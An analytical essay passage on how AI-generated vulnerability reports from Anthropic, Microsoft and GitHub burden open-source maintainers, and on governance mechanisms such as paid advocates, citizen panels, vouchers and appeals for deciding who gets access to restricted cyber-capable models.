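curl's experience shows how the complaint has changed. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg ended the project's paid rewards for finding flaws because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that the problem shifted in the spring, when the reports became good and there were too many of them. Linus Torvalds' complaint about the kernel's security list dates from this second period, as does the rise in OpenSSL's messages from about nine a month to roughly 70 by August.

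A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, has said that reading and understanding a report takes 30 minutes to an hour. If OpenSSL's messages take as long, the time its team spends reading them rose from 4.5 to 9 hours a month to 35 to 70, not counting any time spent writing code. Some of the messages are only enquiries, which probably take less time, but the reading could still easily take up all the time a volunteer with a day job has.

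Even a good model produces many reports that turn out to be wrong. According to Garrity, Mythos had reported five findings in curl by May, one of which proved to be a vulnerability. In November Stenberg said that Anthropic had sent 45 more. Of the 34 published so far, VulnCheck counts 19 that were not vulnerabilities, six of low severity and nine awaiting assessment. Attackers and many researchers have searched curl's code for years, so other projects may get more out of such reports. But people outside Anthropic still had to spend time on the 19 wrong ones.

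### Fewer reports, with a repair attached

GitHub and Microsoft tried a different method in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a repair before anyone contacted the maintainers. The human checking took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in a released version.

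How the pilot compares with Anthropic's 12 per cent depends on what counts as a repair. The pilot's rate is 56 per cent if a fix in the project's code is enough, and 14 per cent if the fix must be in a new release that users can install. Anthropic says on its dashboard that it counts released fixes, but its glossary includes any patch that has "landed". The 14 per cent may also rise soon if the pilot's maintainers release more of their fixes.

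The six projects weren't typical either. They include ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, their software is downloaded more than 20 billion times a month, and all six had already received support from a GitHub security fund. A lone volunteer might not manage 55 repairs even with perfect reports. Results from KIberblick's own scanning project, which is similarly small, also support checking first. KIberblick reported 120 flaws to 15 projects and says 80 per cent have been fixed.

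Doing this for all 680 projects on Anthropic's list, at two days each, would take about six working years if one researcher checks each project, or 43 if all seven researchers are needed each time, not counting the earlier filtering. Skilled researchers are scarce, but this looks affordable for companies the size of Anthropic or Microsoft, so it is fair to ask why volunteers still do so much of the checking.

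### What maintainers asked for

Maintainers have asked for different things, and developers have met some requests much better than others.

A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. AI can write patches, but when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex flaws for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they rarely got a patch that closed every known line of attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The team picked hard cases and newer models have since come out, so the success rate is probably higher now, but a maintainer still has to check each patch.

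The GitHub fund pays maintainers to take part in a three-week security programme. By August 2025 it had supported 71 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025). Anthropic has donated money through the Linux Foundation and works with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort reports. There seems to be no public figure for how much of this money reached the people who maintain the 680 projects, or how many hours of work it paid for.

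Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches, while others asked for every finding at once. The total number of reported flaws kept growing by about 150 a week, but it is impossible to tell from that average whether Anthropic respected the individual requests. Anthropic would have to publish the number of reports each project received, along with what each had asked for.

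Since October, maintainers of important open-source projects have been able to request free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the service as a way around Anthropic's shortage of human reviewers. A project joins only if its maintainers choose to, which is an improvement on being scanned by strangers. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws, so maintainers with the largest backlogs are the least likely to benefit.

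Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, concludes that GitHub's AI code reviewer, introduced in 2025, added to maintainers' overall burden in the projects that adopted it. Maintainers got through people's proposed changes faster, but they received many more proposals, and those from bots took longer to review. The study covers ordinary code changes, so it is only indirect evidence about security repairs.

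Access is the easiest of the four requests for AI developers to grant, and the one they have done most to meet. But maintainers' most common complaint is about time. The Linux Foundation could help with that through Akrites, which promises checked reports with patches attached. The figures above measure Anthropic's and Microsoft's work, and Akrites has not yet published its own, so nobody can say whether it has saved maintainers any time.

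### Small firms

There is very little evidence on small firms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many small firms have access to its restricted models, and there seem to be no figures on how quickly they install the resulting patches.

The available evidence suggests that people who had no seat benefit mostly indirectly. Few small suppliers matter to as many people as the partners Anthropic added in June. Claude Security began as a product for enterprise customers. A small shop can still benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes something the shop uses, as long as the shop installs the update.

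The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30 per cent, and that three in five teams released code faster than security reviewers could check it. These headline results don't separate small firms from large ones. A firm with one developer may well be worse off than average because it has nobody to pass the false alarms to, but this is a guess.

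A useful study would compare the share of small firms running the repaired version of a program 30 days after the repair is released with the share of large firms doing so. Software makers whose products check for updates probably have much of the data already.

### Universities

Even when a developer grants university researchers access, they may not be able to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) reviewed the public terms, as of 19 September 2026, of 15 schemes that offer researchers AI models or computing power. Ten met the study's criteria, and AI developers run six of those. Most offer ordinary models or computing credits, so the results apply to restricted models only by analogy.

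Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, expected to find hidden conditions for entry but mostly didn't. Nine of the ten schemes stated who was eligible. There were more gaps about what happened after the award. Six schemes didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about use or results. In eight or nine, depending on which of two AI-assisted readings is used, the terms didn't establish that a researcher who won an award could begin the intended use without further action by the university. That count includes unclear cases, and the two readings often disagreed about individual schemes.

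Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between having an award and having permission to use it. After receiving a workspace with 25 seats, Lavinda asked the university's IT department whether students could use it under supervision with public data. University policy required staff to ask even about free AI products. Lavinda received a support ticket but still had no substantive answer 18 days later.

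One slow reply at one university proves little about others, and the department may have had good reasons to be careful. But the study shows that a developer can list those 25 seats as access granted while nobody is using them, much as a high count of discovered flaws can hide how few have been repaired. A university with lawyers and an established approval process will start research with the same award sooner than one without them.

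### Protection without a say

The public gets some benefit from restricted access. Mozilla, which tested Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anyone who updates the browser gets those repairs free, without applying to a programme or knowing that one exists. This is the best evidence for the claim that an intermediary or a chosen few can help everyone else. It comes from an organisation whose paid engineers repair its own product and send the result directly to users.

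The claim is much weaker for software that depends on volunteers, where seven of every eight reported flaws had no known patch in November. It is weakest for devices that owners rarely update, because nobody publishes figures on whether repairs reach those devices.

This kind of protection gives people no influence over what gets repaired first. Firefox users didn't ask for browsers to come before hospital equipment, and patients who would prefer the reverse have nobody to tell. If Anthropic changed its priorities, neither group would necessarily find out.

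The public can also suffer from decisions it had no part in. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it could no longer handle the volume in private. KIberblick quotes the project as calling that volume an "avalanche". The change saves the maintainers work and is probably sensible for minor flaws, but attackers can now read about some of them before a fix exists. The people who run curl on their phones and in their cars had no say in the change or in the surge of reports that led to it.

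## Ways to give scattered groups a real say

Electricity customers are about as scattered as the people who run curl on their phones. US states have traditionally let one company supply each area while a commission sets its prices. Few households will hire an expert to argue over a few dollars on a bill, so since the early 1970s, 33 states have paid someone to argue for them.

### Paid advocates for electricity customers

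A state consumer advocate has no vote on utility prices, but it sees everything a company files with the state utility commission, can call its own witnesses and can appeal to the state courts. The commission has to answer the advocate's arguments, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. In 2006, for example, the utility ComEd asked to earn 11 per cent a year on its shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers in Illinois, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 per cent, and the commission allowed 10.045 per cent.

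Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined 1,349 price reviews from 1980 to 2007 and found that commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed companies returns about 0.45 percentage points lower than those in states without one. The difference cost the average company $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 per cent of its operating income, and would take $6.12 off a household's annual bill.

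Households in states with an advocate gained about seven times as much from paying less relative to businesses, which saved a typical household about $42 a year. Most of the benefit therefore came from other customers, presumably including some small shops, rather than from the electricity company. Most advocates are supposed to represent all customers, but elected politicians usually appoint them, and households have more votes than shops. This is a good reason to give small firms and the public separate advocates in any dispute over AI.

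The $42 estimate is shaky because only three states created an advocate during the years it covers. The finding on returns is firmer because 16 states created theirs after 1980. States that set up an advocate may have been friendlier to consumers anyway, so Fremeth and colleagues used the existence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an advocate, and found a larger effect of 0.83 points. But a state with an ombudsman may also appoint commissioners who favour consumers, so the correction isn't fully convincing.

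The average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. An office for maintainers on $2 million a year would cost 2 per cent of what Anthropic committed in credits when it launched Glasswing. But it would have to choose its cases. Electricity advocates had more effect on companies that dominated their state, probably because they concentrated on the largest cases. A maintainers' advocate might likewise neglect little-known projects.

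The National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP, 2022) lists state budgets, fees on utility bills, membership dues and donations among the ways to pay for advocates. In AI, a fee set by law would be the safest way to pay for an advocate, because a developer couldn't withdraw the money after losing an argument.

The commission's duty to decide on the evidence is harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI could listen to an advocate and then do what they had already planned, and only a contract or a law could change that. Legislatures don't create advocates just because people need them. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions were a better predictor than rising fuel costs of which states would create them.

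### A third party in the negotiations

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving outsiders more power than a consumer advocate has. They argue that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, which saves both a lot of pointless conflict. But the same closeness lets the company win over, or "capture", the regulator. This creates a dilemma, because moving officials around or limiting their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder.

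One proposal is to add a public-interest group to dealings between a regulator and the companies it regulates. The group would see the same information as the regulator, join the negotiations and be able to take legal action if the regulator didn't. If this applied to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, a maintainers' organisation would review applications alongside the company and US officials, and could contest a refusal.

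On this theory, some regulatory capture is desirable. An official who becomes friendly with a well-behaved company may stop demanding useless paperwork, which harms no one. Capture becomes harmful when the official also stops responding to cheating, and a third party involved in their dealings can notice when that happens.

A company can also win over the public-interest group, with grants, jobs or early access to a model. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want other groups to be able to challenge that group and take its place. Braithwaite had worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s, when it could afford to send people to only about 50 standards committees at a time. The federation declined some invitations "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes instead. The standards body kept the federation informed because it expected trouble if the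 federation later found out it had been left out.

A credible threat to attend meetings can therefore give volunteers some of the influence they would have by attending. But the threat depends on getting the drafts and minutes, because maintainers can't challenge a representative for conceding too much if they never learn what that person agreed to.

Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. The electricity study supports part of the theory, since advocates with information and a right of appeal seem to change decisions, but it didn't test whether those advocates stay independent.

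### Letting maintainers choose between intermediaries

Coalitions such as Akrites and Athena mainly compete for companies. They would have more reason to compete for maintainers if maintainers controlled some of the coalitions' funding. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a proposal by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter that could give maintainers this control. The state would give every citizen a voucher to pass to an organisation of their choice, which would exchange it for public money.

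Suppose AI developers put $1 million a year into such a scheme for 10,000 verified maintainers. Each maintainer would get a $100 voucher a year to assign to an intermediary. An intermediary chosen by 2,000 maintainers would get $200,000, enough for one or two staff, and would lose the money if they moved their vouchers elsewhere. The vouchers would also show that it could claim to speak for only those 2,000.

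There seems to be no evidence on how vouchers would work for open source. People might open fake accounts to collect them, and employers might tell their staff where to send theirs. Many maintainers would probably ignore the scheme. The organisers should leave the money for unused vouchers unspent, since sharing it among the existing intermediaries would reward them for support they hadn't won.

### Panels of citizens

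One way to give hospital patients or phone owners a say in AI policy is to choose a few people by lot, pay them and give them time to learn about the subject. They can then make a considered choice, which nobody can expect from every patient or phone owner given a voucher to spend on AI policy. They also don't need to raise money or win votes, and companies can't know in advance whom to lobby.

AI developers have run several experiments in public participation, most of them more like surveys than juries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a test model on the results. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers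 with its written rules and changed some of them.

These exercises suggest that ordinary people will give useful answers about AI. But the questions were about how a model should behave, not who should get access to one too dangerous for general release. The companies also chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

Secrecy need not rule out a lay panel. US federal grand juries, which decide whether to bring criminal charges, consist of 16 to 23 members of the public who are bound to secrecy. However, grand jurors hear mostly from the prosecutor, and critics complain that they usually do as the prosecutor asks. A citizens' panel that heard only from Anthropic might defer to the company in the same way, so it would need someone else, such as a paid advocate, to question the company's account.

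### Criteria, reasons and an appeal

Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for decisions, setting deadlines and allowing appeals would help people who have been refused access, whether or not anybody represents them. Anthropic already does some of this. Its guide to the Cyber Verification Program gives target review times of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though heavy demand was making Red Team reviews take longer than that. Specialized Access has no target. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits, which makes a slow review less harmful.

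Anthropic promises applicants a decision or a request for more information, but not reasons for a refusal. It suggests that rejected applicants reapply if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Without reasons, they have to guess which part of their evidence was weak. The new application also goes to Anthropic, which doesn't mention an appeal to anyone else.

An independent appeals process need not cost much. If 5,000 organisations and people applied each year, Anthropic refused one in five, and one in ten of the refused applicants appealed, there would be 100 appeals. At two working days each, one full-time reviewer could just about handle them. The reviewer could see confidential evidence about misuse and give the applicant a summary that wouldn't help attackers.

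The reviewer would need a deadline and the power to change the decision. Namecheap won its case against ICANN over .org prices more than three years after the contract that removed the price caps, and the caps were not restored. A ruling that slow would be useless to a maintainer, because open models catch up with frontier models in about half a year.

An appeal can correct a decision that breaks the criteria, but it can't fix unfair criteria, such as a ranking by number of users that puts small countries last.

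### What became of the independent body

In April, in one sentence near the end of its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for "continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". The body could bring together private and public organisations. Anthropic gave no date, budget or rule for filling seats, and did not say that the body would choose who could use the company's models.

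The June announcement of Glasswing's expansion did not mention the suggestion, although Anthropic was by then talking to third parties about reviewing and patching far more open-source flaws. In August Anthropic named Akrites and Gold Eagle among the joint efforts it had helped support. They do some of the work that an independent body might have taken on, but companies fund Akrites, the US government runs Gold Eagle, and neither effort decides who gets access.

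Anthropic meanwhile made its own programmes more permanent. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Glasswing and the older verification scheme as separate routes to trusted access over the previous six months. The new programme combined them under Anthropic's control. Two days later Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a long-term commitment that includes sending engineers to help defend power grids and water systems. The company acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

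Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced an independent body by early December. Such a body could still be useful, but scattered groups would gain little if it only coordinated repairs and didn't set the criteria for access or hear appeals. A body that brings together "organizations" could also consist entirely of companies and government agencies, with no obvious place for most maintainers, who are individuals.

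### Nine seats and 100 places

Suppose a developer creates an independent panel of nine members and gives them two weeks to allot 100 new places among 400 applicants. They must keep secret what the model can do and what the applicants reveal about their own weaknesses. If three members read each application for 20 minutes, the reading alone takes 400 hours, or about 44 hours per member, which unpaid volunteers with jobs could hardly manage.

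By the last day, 99 places are taken and three applicants remain: a large bank, a file-compression library that thousands of programs use and one person maintains, and a water company in a small foreign country.

The nine companies that fund the programme each send an employee to the panel, so it has plenty of time and expertise. But one member's company sells security software to the bank, and another's competes with an applicant. Axios pointed out in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, so a sponsor may have a reason to keep a rival out. The sponsors know how much damage an attack on the bank would do, and they probably choose the bank. They could easily overlook the library, even if their own products contain it.

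**Nine elected maintainers.** Two weeks is too short to hold an election, so open-source projects must have elected the panel beforehand. If each project has nine votes and the nine candidates with the most votes win, an organised 30 per cent of voters could take every seat if the others split their votes. Under the single transferable vote, where voters rank candidates and surplus votes pass to their next choices, any group that makes up just over a tenth of voters (501 of 5,000, for example) can be sure of a seat. This panel understands why the library matters and would probably pick it, but the water company would have needed a supporter on the panel to be chosen.

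One option is a panel of **four advocates and five people chosen by lot**. The advocates are publicly funded and represent maintainers, small firms, public services and users abroad. The water company and the library would each have an advocate. The bank would not, but banks usually have other ways to be heard. The five people chosen by lot can outvote the advocates and have no customers or constituents to please. Their choices would be hard to predict and might be wrong.

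| Panel | Who can object | Who learns the reasons | Who remains unheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Other sponsors, and applicants who know one | The nine companies | Maintainers, most small firms, the public, people abroad |
| Elected maintainers | Any member during the two weeks; voters at the next election | The nine members; voters only after repairs are out | Projects not on the voting list, firms that write no code, the public |
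| Advocates and lot | Any advocate, on behalf of a group | The nine members and the advocates' vetted staff | Groups without an advocate, and minorities the lot misses |

Random selection can easily miss small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the population has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of having no member on a randomly chosen panel of five. Background checks could make this worse by excluding people with debts or few official records. If the panel is drawn from one country's voters, people served by a foreign water company cannot be chosen.

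None of the three panels gives refused applicants a right to appeal. The developer could add one by holding back ten of the 100 places for appeals, which an outside reviewer would settle over the following two weeks. Without reserved places, an applicant could win an appeal and find no places left. Ten deserving applicants would have to wait two weeks longer for access, which seems acceptable.

### Working within two weeks and in secret

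Paid advocates cope well with a short deadline because their office already exists and its staff can pass security checks in advance. People chosen by lot can also meet one if the organisers keep a trained and vetted pool. Training 50 people for three days at $300 a day each would cost $45,000, plus the security checks. Elections work if they happen well before anyone applies.

Competition between intermediaries makes secrets harder to keep. If three rival bodies of nine people all see the applications, 27 people hold the secrets instead of nine. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the risk of at least one leak rises from about 9 per cent to 24 per cent. Rival bodies should therefore compete before anyone sees the applications, for the right to appoint a member or argue for a group.

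Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group full standing. This can work when proceedings are secret, but only if the group trusts its staff to act without consulting members, because they can't ask 5,000 maintainers about an application that describes an unrepaired flaw. The staff could ask the maintainers in advance how to weigh a neglected library against a bank, and then follow the answer. An AI developer could also publish the criteria for granting access months before the panel meets, since they reveal no flaws.

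A panel may have to withhold its detailed reasons until the flaws are repaired, and it could be tempted to revise them in the meantime. To guard against this, it could use Anthropic's method for unrepaired flaws and publish a hash of its reasons on the day of the decision, then the reasons themselves later, so that readers can check that they haven't changed. An applicant who needs to appeal immediately can't learn the reasons from a hash, so they should get a summary at once.

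### Maintainers, small firms and the public

Maintainers can use every remedy here because package libraries and code-hosting sites list many of them. They can vote for a panel, assign vouchers or send instructions through project representatives such as those at Commonhaus. The lists would leave out some people, and a lone maintainer who never reads announcements might not vote, but organisers could at least measure turnout and find out which kinds of project were missing.

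Small firms are partly listed too, in business registers and trade associations. If millions of firms held an election on a subject most have never considered, it would probably attract the few with something to sell. A paid advocate who surveyed a random sample of small firms would likely learn more about the rest, and could report where the firms' interests conflict.

The public can't be listed as users of particular software, because most people don't know what runs in their phone or hospital. Electing someone to represent them would repeat ICANN's difficulties on a larger scale. A paid advocate can still act for them if a law provides the money and the right to see evidence and appeal. An advisory committee such as ICANN's At-Large mostly lacks those rights. Elected politicians could remove the advocate, and citizens chosen by lot could set the advocate's priorities, such as whether hospitals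 should come before banks.

People in other countries would still depend on the goodwill of politicians they can't vote out. Their own governments or consumer groups could appoint an advocate, much as the EU funds ANEC to represent consumers in standards work. The developer would have to recognise the advocate's right to be heard and to appeal, and the US government would have to let the advocate see the evidence. That permission may be the hardest thing to get, given that the June directive shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees.
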